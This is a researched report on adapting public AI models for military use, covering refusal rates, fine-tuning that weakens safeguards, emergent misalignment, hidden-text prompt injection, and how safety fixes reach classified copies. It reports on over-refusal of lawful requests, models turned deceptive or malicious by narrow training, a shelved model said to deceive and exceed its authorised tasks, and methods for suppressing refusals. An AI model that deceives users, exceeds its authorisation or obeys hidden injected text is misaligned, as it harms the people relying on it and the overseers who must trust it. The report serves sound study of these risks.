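Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised. But Meta had few ways to enforce its terms on people who had already downloaded the weights, as RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, also noted in a commentary on ChatBIT. Within days of the Reuters report, Meta announced that US defence agencies could use Llama.

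Each side can then download and examine the other's base model. Neither can see the other's fine-tuning data or finished variant, so each is in the same position as the attacker in Tan and colleagues' experiments. The two sides are about equally exposed if they use the same release, and less evenly if they use different generations, as when the American contractor Scale AI built on Llama 3 and the Chinese researchers built on Llama 2.

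A shared base model also creates a dilemma for whoever finds a weakness in it. If American researchers publish the weakness, every user can guard against it, including the Chinese army. If they keep it secret in order to exploit it, American companies and allied forces that use the model remain exposed, and Chinese researchers may find it too. If only the opponent used the model, secrecy would not leave American or allied users exposed.

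Closed models do not avoid the problem entirely. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents found that military researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which did not require access to the weights (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). If the effect that Angell and colleagues measured in small models also holds for large ones, such training would make the Chinese systems more like the American models. A weakness that Chinese researchers find in their own system would then be more likely to exist in ChatGPT or Claude and in their military variants.

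## What changes when a consumer model is adapted for military work?

A supplier that adapts a public model for the military usually wants to change only a little of the model's behaviour. Refusals are the clearest candidate. A public chatbot should probably not tell a stranger how to grow a dangerous microbe or lay an ambush, but a health official or a soldier may need that information for work.

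In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not describe the prompts, but a disease agency has routine reasons to ask about pathogens, a subject on which caution is reasonable for a public chatbot. Amodei told Michael by email that the issue was "now almost resolved", but government lawyers still raised it repeatedly in their case against Anthropic. The court found no sign that the agency blamed the refusals on malice or carelessness, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved them.

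### "Minimal refusal rates"

In at least one contract, the Pentagon sought models that refuse fewer requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement, labelled P00003, which the Pentagon released under the Freedom of Information Act. OpenAI was to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The unredacted text gives no examples of requests the models should stop refusing.

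OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that this wording is in their contract, but there was some reason to think it was. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, recorded OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon also confirmed to The Intercept that the document containing the wording was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised to provide the correct one later. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it.

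OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon had proposed the wording in a draft, OpenAI had rejected it and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase is not in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which alone would not rule out an earlier one. The version OpenAI signed on 27 February has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted everything under it, so the public cannot check what OpenAI agreed to.

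A model trained for "minimal refusal" can still have safeguards. It can answer nearly every military question while running behind filters, and its training can still discourage it from deceiving its users. Khlaaf, however, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". OpenAI said in February that it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. A company could keep that promise while training a model to refuse less.

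### How often do models refuse military questions?

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions. US Army veterans wrote the questions to be realistic examples of what soldiers often ask and a model might treat as unsafe. The table gives the results for some of the models.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Gave a vague or evasive reply | Gave a blank reply |
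|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI, open weights) | 3.0% | 97.0% | 0% | 0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military version of gpt-oss-20b) | 3.0% | 96.7% | 0.3% | 0% |

These rates overstate how often a soldier would meet a refusal in daily work, because the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if public ones look unsuitable. Refusals were rare in *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. No model refused more than 1.7% of them. Johns and colleagues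 had removed violent content from the questions, though, and picking an option is an easier request to grant than explaining a tactic. Both studies tested older models than those the Pentagon was installing in late 2026, and neither included Claude Gov or ChatGPT Mil.

The blank replies probably came from filters outside the model, which a supplier can leave out of a military deployment. The other refusals come from the model's weights, and the last two rows of the table suggest that military training does not automatically remove them. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million questions and answers that language models had written from military documents and websites. The fine-tuned model matched GPT-5 on most of the company's military tests, but it refused the veterans' questions almost exactly as often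 as the original gpt-oss-20b.

The company then edited the weights to suppress refusals. Raising the answer rate from 3% to 69.5% reduced the model's performance on military tasks by about 2%, but raising it to 93% reduced performance by 14%. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that a military model needs its own complete post-training, without examples that teach refusal. This conclusion favours the company, which makes specialised models. Still, the figures suggest that a supplier cannot remove refusals without affecting the model's other behaviour.

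### Harmless training can weaken safeguards

EdgeRunner 20B kept its refusals, but many fine-tuned models lose theirs even when nobody intends it. If every new example is a request followed by a helpful answer, nothing in the training rewards refusal, and the changes to the weights can weaken whatever made the model refuse.

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, made it comply with almost any harmful request. Fine-tuning it on ordinary collections of helpful answers also weakened its refusals, though less.

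More recent work shows that the effect depends on the kind of data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) tuned seven chat models on harmless datasets. Collections of general instructions with helpful answers usually weakened refusals. One such collection, Alpaca, weakened them in all 21 of its test runs, typically raising compliance with harmful requests by 22 percentage points. Narrow tasks, such as school mathematics, mostly changed compliance by only a few points. Retraining all the weights did more damage than training a small add-on. After refusals had weakened, the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Fine-tuning seems to have damaged the link between recognising a harmful request and declining it, rather than the recognition itself.

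A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each piece of text, lost less than the others. EdgeRunner 20B is also a mixture-of-experts model, and the company trained it in very small steps. Either fact could help explain why it kept its refusals.

Tuning a model on a narrow subject is not always safe. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), a small Llama model tuned on medical questions complied with 33% to 38% of harmful requests on three safety tests. Refusals also vary by chance between training runs. In the experiments with seven chat models, changing only the random seed shifted compliance with harmful requests by up to 26 points. A supplier that retrains a tested military version by the same recipe therefore can't assume that the new version will refuse the same requests.

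Safety tests also need to cover languages other than English. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) recommends repeating them in every language the model will serve, including those missing from the new training data. This matters for models like Claude Gov, which Anthropic tuned to be better at languages important to national security.

### Emergent misalignment

Weakened refusals matter only when someone makes a harmful request, but in 2025 Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can make a model behave badly without one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the user had not asked for. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and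 argued for wiping out humanity.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards for their interesting answers. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Two control experiments helped identify the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code alone did not explain the problem. Models trained on the same kind of flawed code also avoided broad misalignment when the user in the training examples had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. The misalignment seems to have come from training the model to give flawed code to unsuspecting users, rather than from the code itself.

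Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. Wrong advice in each subject caused broad misalignment, while correct advice did not. They traced the effect largely to one pattern of internal activity, which they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made a normal model malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a similar pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size made almost no difference. On this account, narrow training brings out a malicious character that the model had already learned to imitate in general training.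 A public model and its military variant would both have learned that character.

Not every model is susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the code experiment on 12 open models, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their runs. The misalignment also tended to appear after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping training earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. These results are less reassuring for the military, which buys some of the largest models, because the largest models tested were the most susceptible.

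In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and separately measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no change, which confirms that the bad answers caused the misbehaviour. Two models with the same overall score could misbehave in very different ways, so a single score could hide an increase in deception, which might matter more to a commander than an increase in rude answers.

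### Would military training data do the same?

No published study appears to have tested whether fine-tuning on military data causes emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein open their paper with a hypothetical example in which a defence ministry reduces a model's excessive refusals and accidentally produces a model that deceives and sabotages.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence against that example. They tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow ways such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it was not broadly malicious. A low refusal rate alone does not seem to make a model malicious toward its users. However, when Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, those without safety training became more misaligned than those with it. Cutting refusals could therefore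 make a model more likely to become misaligned if its later training contains mistakes.

Lawful military work also differs from the harmful examples in these experiments, in which insecure code and bad medical advice harmed the person who had asked for help. A good strike plan serves the officer who asked for it. The classroom control suggests that this difference matters, since training on the same flawed code did much less harm when the user had a legitimate reason to want it.

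The parallel is incomplete, because a military model may also learn to deceive, write malicious software and help kill people, all for lawful purposes. Nobody knows whether a model trained on many such examples also learns to limit this behavior to lawful purposes. Ordinary errors in the training data may be the more plausible danger. Wang and colleagues found that training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on absurd ones, and that a mix of correct and incorrect answers could also cause it, depending on the share of incorrect ones. A supplier that generates military training data with language models and has other models check it, as EdgeRunner AI did, could let subtle errors through, but it is unknown whether there would be enough of them to matter.

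Any such misalignment might also stay hidden in ordinary tests. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models in the classroom control seemed well behaved until researchers told them the user was teaching a cybersecurity class, after which they gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found the same pattern in models protected during training by an instruction to act as an evil assistant. The instruction gave the models an explanation for the bad code, so they behaved well without the instruction, but prompts that resembled the training still brought out the misalignment. Later training on harmless examples can also hide the problem. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model's good behaviour with about 200 such examples, but their general questions might not have revealed misalignment that appears only in contexts resembling the training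 that caused it, which for a military variant would be military work.

### Are public values a handicap?

Pentagon officials have the opposite fear, that the values companies train into models for the public will make those models worse at military work. In early 2026 Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael wrote in March that Claude was a "black box" that could contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

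The refusal rates support Hegseth's complaint, at least for public models. Refusals are easy to notice, but a model that answers while leaving out the most aggressive option, or exaggerating the risks of an attack, would be harder to catch. The evasive replies in the veterans' test come closest to this, but in those the model avoided the question rather than distorting its answer. The district court noted that the government's record did not explain why the Pentagon's own tests would miss hidden biases. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

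Public models have tended to act aggressively in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, and no model chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), five older models each played eight imaginary countries, and all five escalated, sometimes suddenly. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual post-training.

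These games reveal little about how a deployed military variant would behave. In them, public models made a leader's decisions by choosing from a list of moves, whereas military staff mostly use models to analyse information and draft text for the people who decide. The models may also have treated the crisis as a game. But the result for the unadjusted GPT-4 suggests that post-training affects how readily a model escalates. That version had not been trained to follow instructions either, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of safety training. Still, a supplier that changes the post-training for military use could make the model more or less prone to escalate, and only a test of the adapted version would show which.

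### Which tests still count after adaptation?

Results on tests of knowledge and general skill carry over best. FitzGerald and colleagues compared EdgeRunner 20B with its public base on six general tests, each at three settings, and found one significant decline in 18 comparisons. The evidence covers only one model, tested by its own maker, but it suggests that a public model's scores in science or mathematics are a reasonable first estimate for a lightly adapted variant. They are less reliable for a variant with much heavier retraining.

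Refusal tests have to be repeated on every adapted release, because further training can change what a model refuses even when the data is harmless, and the result can vary with the training method and even the random seed. Public safety tests mostly measure whether a model complies with requests it should refuse from any user. A military buyer also needs to measure whether it refuses lawful requests.

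Results from before adaptation are still somewhat useful for assessing harmful dispositions afterward. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how well aligned its answers would be afterward. But the adapted variant still needs a new test, with prompts that resemble its own training data. If that data is classified, only people with clearance can write the prompts. The Pentagon could add them to the tests it already runs on each new Claude model.

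Some tests would be new, because civilian safety tests barely cover the laws of war. In *ARMOR 2025*, the best models chose the right rule 95.4% of the time and the worst 81.1%, and even strong models did less well on the treatment of prisoners. A model that picks the right rule in a quiz may still fail to apply it when drafting a plan, so a high score is only a minimum requirement.

A bad test result on the public version is therefore more useful to the military than a good one. If the public version deceives its testers, the Pentagon has a specific fault to look for in its own variant, whereas a pass doesn't rule out that fault because the adaptation could have introduced it.

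## Does a safety fix made on one side reach the other?

A company that fixes a fault in its public chatbot can switch every user to the new version overnight, but the Pentagon's copy on a classified network stays the same until someone replaces it or changes the software around it. How far a fix spreads depends mostly on which part of the product the engineers changed.

Suppose researchers discover that a model follows instructions hidden in a document in white text, and leaves out of its summary whatever the hidden text names. The supplier could train a new version that ignores such text, rewrite the system instructions to forbid following instructions found in documents, or add a filter that removes invisible text before the model reads it. If the model can fetch files by itself, the supplier could remove that tool. It could also change its terms to forbid customers from using the model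 on documents from strangers.

| Fix | On the public service | On a military copy on an isolated network |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The supplier switches users to the new model | After testing, when the Pentagon replaces the whole model |
| Changed instructions | The supplier edits the text | Not at all, unless the military operator makes the same edit |
| Filter or monitor | The supplier updates its own software | Not at all, unless the network runs the same software and someone installs the update |
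| Restriction on tools | The supplier removes the tool | Not at all, unless the military operator removes it too |
| Contract rule | The supplier publishes new terms | Not at all, unless the Pentagon agrees to them |

None of these fixes reaches an isolated network automatically. A changed instruction is the easiest to copy, because an engineer with clearance can type in the paragraph of text. It may work less well there, though, since a variant with different post-training can respond differently to the same wording.

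A filter protects only the services that run it, so a better filter on the public service would not help Claude Gov. If OpenAI does update its classified filters from the cloud, it could install the same filter on its public and classified services on the same day, unless Trump's June memorandum requires government approval first.

Restrictions on tools often have no military counterpart. Stopping a public chatbot from opening unknown websites changes nothing on a network with no internet connection, and a military system may have tools that the public product lacks. A new contract rule is the fix least likely to carry over, because the Pentagon now insists on terms that allow "any lawful use".

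### Replacing the whole model

Engineers can often repair conventional software by changing a few files, but to repair Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then run their tests again, comparing the new model's behaviour with baseline results from models and with people's answers. Anthropic's only part in this evaluation is to respond to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

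A fix to the model's weights comes with every other change in the new release. If the new model ignores hidden text but translates Farsi less well, the Pentagon has to decide whether the trade-off is worth it.

The government's case against Anthropic came to depend on this replacement step. Michael's memo of 2 March warned that Anthropic could alter Claude during a military operation, and that the model could "drift", or get worse as the company introduced new data. In a declaration on 17 March, he said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His second declaration, a week later, omitted that claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. Government lawyers eventually told the district court that they feared Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" new version, and that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true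 concern".

Judge Rita Lin was not persuaded, reasoning that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, so the risk was not unique to Anthropic. She also pointed to the Pentagon's tests of each new model, which the government's own lawyers had relied on.

They had an answer to the point about testing. At a hearing, they called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like physical hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). METR's doubts about whether tests can detect harmful tendencies lend this some support. But the difficulty applies to every supplier's models, and to repairs as much as to sabotage, because testers who can't reliably find a hidden flaw can't be sure that a new release has removed one.

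The D.C. Circuit gave the possibility of unwanted updates more weight, since the Pentagon cannot keep using a model "trapped in amber". Bot Mutiny reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the broader procurement law depends on what a company does rather than why. The full court may still reconsider the ruling, which Morse (2026) considered likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

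A repair to the weights reaches the military system through a new release, but a supplier could also use a release to change the model in ways the Pentagon doesn't want. Refusing all updates would prevent those changes but leave every known fault in place.

### Forty-five days

In a hypothetical case, the supplier learns about the hidden-text flaw on day 0 and releases a repaired public model on day 2. The supplier adapts the new model for military use, the cloud companies and the Pentagon test it, and the Pentagon installs it on day 47. The military model therefore still follows hidden text for 45 days after the public model is repaired.

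From day 2, an opponent may learn about the flaw from the supplier's announcement instead of having to find it unaided. If there is no announcement, an opponent who saved the old model's answers can send the new model the same documents and look for differences.

In computer security, attackers can use a fix to find the flaw it repairs. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley and colleagues, 2008) describes software that compared five Microsoft programs before and after security updates and used the differences to generate attacks on copies that had not been updated. The paper warns that sending out updates in stages could let those who receive them first attack those still waiting. Comparing two language models is harder because a new release differs from the old one in many ways unrelated to the flaw.

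A shorter delay gives the opponent less time to work out the flaw, but it also leaves less time for testing. This example assumes that the opponent has a 2% chance of working out the flaw on each day after the public fix. It also assumes that 5% of new releases have a serious new defect, and that each day of testing has a 5% chance of exposing it. Adaptation and installation take five days of the delay, and testing takes the rest. After N days, the chance that the opponent has worked out the flaw is 1 − 0.98ᴺ. After T days of testing, the chance that the release has a serious defect that testing missed is 5% × 0.95ᵀ.

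| Delay after the public fix | Days of testing | Opponent works out the flaw in time | Average days the opponent can use it | A defective new release enters service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 40 | 60% | 16 | 0.6% |
| 30 days | 25 | 45% | 8 | 1.4% |
| 10 days | 5 | 18% | 1 | 3.9% |

Cutting the delay from 45 days to 30 halves the expected time the opponent can use the flaw, but more than doubles the chance of installing a defective release. Which matters more depends on the existing flaw and the possible defects in the new release. If an opponent is already hiding text in documents that analysts read, the Pentagon should hurry. If the flaw is minor and the new release has changed a great deal, it can wait, which also gives millions of members of the public time to try the release first.

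In this example, Hegseth's target of 30 days from public release would fall on day 32, and the Pentagon would miss it by 15 days. The target is the same for an urgent repair as for a release that only writes slightly better. It also applies only to new models, so if the supplier fixes the public service on day 2 by adding a filter, without changing the weights, the 30 days never begin. The military copy can then keep the flaw indefinitely without anyone missing a deadline.

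On day 3, an engineer on the classified network could install a small program that strips hidden text. The Pentagon could then test the new model thoroughly without leaving the old one exposed for 45 days. Such stopgaps work best when the fault has a recognisable form, and nobody can write a simple filter for a tendency to deceive.

Switching suppliers is much too slow to serve as a stopgap. The news site MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon had completed only about two thirds of the transition by June 2026, more than three months after the order to remove Anthropic's products.

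### When a repair causes the failure

In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that organisations were racing to patch software flaws that AI had found, and that patching can itself cause failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

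The case involved software patches, not the replacement of a language model, so it can't be used to estimate how often a hurried model release would go wrong. But it shows that even an agency with extensive technical expertise can lose a service while trying to make it safer. A classified network may also run other programs that need the model's answers in a particular format, and a new release could break those programs even if it were safer in every respect.

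A supplier that updates filters from the cloud can spread a mistake as quickly as a fix. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. If OpenAI sent a faulty filter update to its public and classified services at the same time, the update could interrupt both. Updating the public service first would expose mistakes before they reached the military, but the military would wait longer for fixes.

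### Fixes that one side does not want

Some fixes that help the public hinder military work. Suppose people pose as students to get a chatbot's help with growing a dangerous microbe, and the supplier trains the next release to refuse such requests more often. Scientists who work on the Pentagon's defences against biological weapons would lose answers they need. If the same release also contains the repair for hidden text, they can't accept one change without the other.

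The supplier can separate the repair from the refusals by training the repair into the common base and adding the refusals only to the public version. It can also leave the refusals out of the weights and put them in a filter that only the public service runs. Both approaches make it easier for the Pentagon to accept new releases quickly, but the military model would then give the microbe instructions to a careless or malicious insider.

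The D.C. Circuit's ruling may make suppliers more nervous about adding refusals. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the law's definition of a supply-chain risk includes manipulating a product to "deny" its operation. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", and it required no hostile motive. Read literally, those words could cover a company that trains its model to refuse more requests in order to protect the public.

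That goes further than the ruling, which concerned restrictions in a contract. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court, so it has reason to stress how far the decision might reach. But the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, also worried about its reach. She thought Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She wrote that, under the majority's reading, a contractor able and willing to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same designation.

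Supporters of the government see the supplier's power as the problem. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that backed the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, said a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". His objection is strongest when the supplier adds a refusal without telling anyone, since an officer might discover it in the middle of an operation. It is weaker if the supplier lists the new refusals and the Pentagon can test for them before installing the release.

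Disclosure would therefore be better for both sides. Without it, a supplier that fears a designation might leave a whole safety update out of the military version to avoid an argument over one part of it.

### Carrying a fix through military training

A fix can be lost between the public and military models even when both sides want it. If the supplier repairs the public model and then repeats the military fine-tuning, that training may weaken the repair, just as harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals. The experiments on refusals did not test resistance to hidden text, but that resistance also depends on post-training that later training can change.

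The simplest protection is to test for the original flaw after the last round of training. The supplier can send the documents that exposed it with the new release, and testers on the classified network can try them on the finished military version. They should also reword the documents, since a model may have learned to ignore one hidden sentence without learning to ignore hidden text in general.

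A method called task arithmetic could spare the supplier from repeating the military training for every repair. It treats a training change as something that engineers can add to another model. They subtract each of the old public model's weights from the corresponding weight in the repaired one, then add the differences to the military model:

New military weights = military weights + (repaired public weights − old public weights)

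Adding the military adaptation (the military weights minus the old public weights) to the repaired public model gives the same result.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) showed in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* that simple sums like this can change a model's behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on toxic text, then subtracted the resulting change from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model still predicted ordinary text almost as well.

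In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024), Bhardwaj, Do and Poria used the method to restore safety that fine-tuning had damaged. They worked out which change in the weights made a model safer and added it to the fine-tuned versions. Measured harmfulness fell from 18.6% to 5.1% in models tuned with a small add-on, and from 9.2% to 1.5% in models with all their weights retrained. A military supplier would need something close to this, although these models had been fine-tuned for civilian tasks.

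*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) moved fine-tuning changes from one model release to another. For example, the researchers added the weight changes from fine-tuning Llama 3.0 to the base model of Llama 3.1. Without further training, the resulting models often performed about as well as models fine-tuned in the usual way. The method worked best when the two releases were so similar that blending their weights also produced a good model.

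The method requires both models to have the same number of weights in the same arrangement, so a repair cannot move this way from a small model to a larger one or from ChatGPT to Claude. These experiments also used much smaller models than the ones the Pentagon buys. The sum is an untested set of weights, which needs the same tests as any other new release. In the invented example, testing takes 40 of the 45 days, so a faster way to adapt the model would save less than a week.

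Task arithmetic could be more useful where the government has fine-tuned a model on secret data. The supplier could send the difference between its old and repaired weights, and government engineers could add it to their own version without showing the supplier the data or the result. With an open-weight model such as Llama, the engineers could calculate the difference themselves.

### When the supplier shelves a release

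Companies sometimes respond to a fault by not releasing the model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

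No published rule extends such a decision to deliveries to the Pentagon. The 30-day target runs from public release, so the Pentagon could not use it to demand a shelved model. But the target does not stop OpenAI from supplying an unreleased model either. OpenAI has promised not to supply models with the "guardrails off", which leaves open whether it would supply a model that has its guardrails but fails an alignment test. The contract section on OpenAI's national security models might answer this, but the government redacted it.

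A government can get access to a model without waiting for a general release, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos. In April 2026 Anthropic announced an initiative to deploy Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. It briefed senior officials before giving any outsider access to the model, and later gave access to government partners. The district court cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy Mythos while the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's other products. A supplier could have good reasons to treat government and general users differently, for instance if a model is so good at finding software flaws that defenders should have it first.

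The reported faults in GPT-6.1 Astra give no such reason. A model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions is at least as dangerous on a military network as in a consumer app, and military fine-tuning is unlikely to remove those tendencies by accident. If OpenAI had shelved the model only because it too readily answered questions from the public about pathogens, the Pentagon could more reasonably have asked for it.

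Shelving a model also delays any safety fixes it contains. OpenAI's next model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). Any fix that existed only in the shelved model's weights would have had to wait for that release, unless OpenAI also trained it into an older model. Military users would then have had to wait for testing as well.

### Fixes that begin on the military side

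If an intelligence analyst finds a fault first, the Pentagon and its contractors can immediately change the instructions, filters or tools on their own network. The public product doesn't benefit from those changes unless someone tells the supplier about the fault, and a description of it may be classified.

Fixing a fault in the weights usually requires the supplier's help. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback. Suppose analysts notice that the model misreads dates in intercepted Farsi messages. They can't send Anthropic the messages, but they may be able to describe the mistake. Anthropic can then write harmless letters and invoices that reproduce it, and train the next base model to read the dates correctly. That would help a Farsi-speaking student as much as the analysts.

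A government complaint does not always lead to a change for all users. The district court's account of the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention contains no sign that Anthropic resolved them by making the public model less cautious, and it had no obvious reason to do so.

Fixes to a military variant can also reach civilian officials. In August 2025, Anthropic announced an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches. Until Trump's ban, a fix prompted by a soldier's complaint could have reached a court or a congressional office through Claude Gov, even if Anthropic never added it to the public model.

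If the fix does go into the shared base model, the military analysts who reported the fault may be the last to receive it. The supplier can release the new public model at once, while the military version still needs weeks of adaptation and testing. During those weeks, an opponent can compare the old and new public models to look for the fault that analysts are still working around. The supplier could delay the public release until the Pentagon has installed its version, but that would leave everyone else exposed to a known fault for longer.

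## Who finds out when the model fails?

A supplier can repair only the faults it hears about, and how it hears about them depends on where the model failed.

| Failure | The company | The Pentagon | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a customer bad advice | Learns of it if the customer complains or a monitor flags it | Learns of it if it becomes public | Learns of it if the customer, a journalist or a court publicises it |
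| A model breaks out of a company's test | Holds the records, but may not read them for months | Depends on the company or the victim | Depends on the company or the victim |
| Claude Gov misleads an analyst | Knows only what the Pentagon passes on | Holds the records, but someone has to notice | Depends on a leak, a lawsuit or an official release |

### A question Anthropic could not answer

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Intercept describes it as an American airstrike. US Central Command was using Claude through Maven at the time. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the command used it to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. When a Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei about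 the school in June, he said he did not know what role Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). He added that the use would not have broken Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

None of this shows that Claude suggested the school as a target. The OECD's public database of AI incidents has an entry headed *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026), but an AI system wrote the summary, which says only that Claude was "reportedly involved". The entry also says it is uncertain how Claude was used. If the model did contribute, for instance by relying on an outdated description of a building, the public version of Claude might make the same mistake for a delivery company, and Anthropic would have no reason to look for it.

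Amodei's answer fits what the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found about the company's access. Anthropic depends on feedback, and it told the court that, apart from the dispute over usage restrictions, it had "only ever received positive feedback about Claude's performance" from government customers. Claude may have worked well, but Anthropic would have received the same feedback if analysts had worked around its faults without reporting them, or had been unable to describe them to anyone without a clearance.

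A supplier takes a risk when it asks questions. One reason Michael's memo of 2 March gave for treating Anthropic as a threat was that its leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active military operations. He later explained that this referred to a comment an unnamed executive had made to a software vendor. The district court noted that the record did not show whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or about Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. The court ruled the designation unlawful, but another supplier might still hesitate to ask a contractor how its model had performed.

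OpenAI may see more, since it says it keeps security-cleared engineers involved in its classified deployment. But an engineer who sees ChatGPT fail on a secret document may not be allowed to describe the failure to the colleagues who train the public model.

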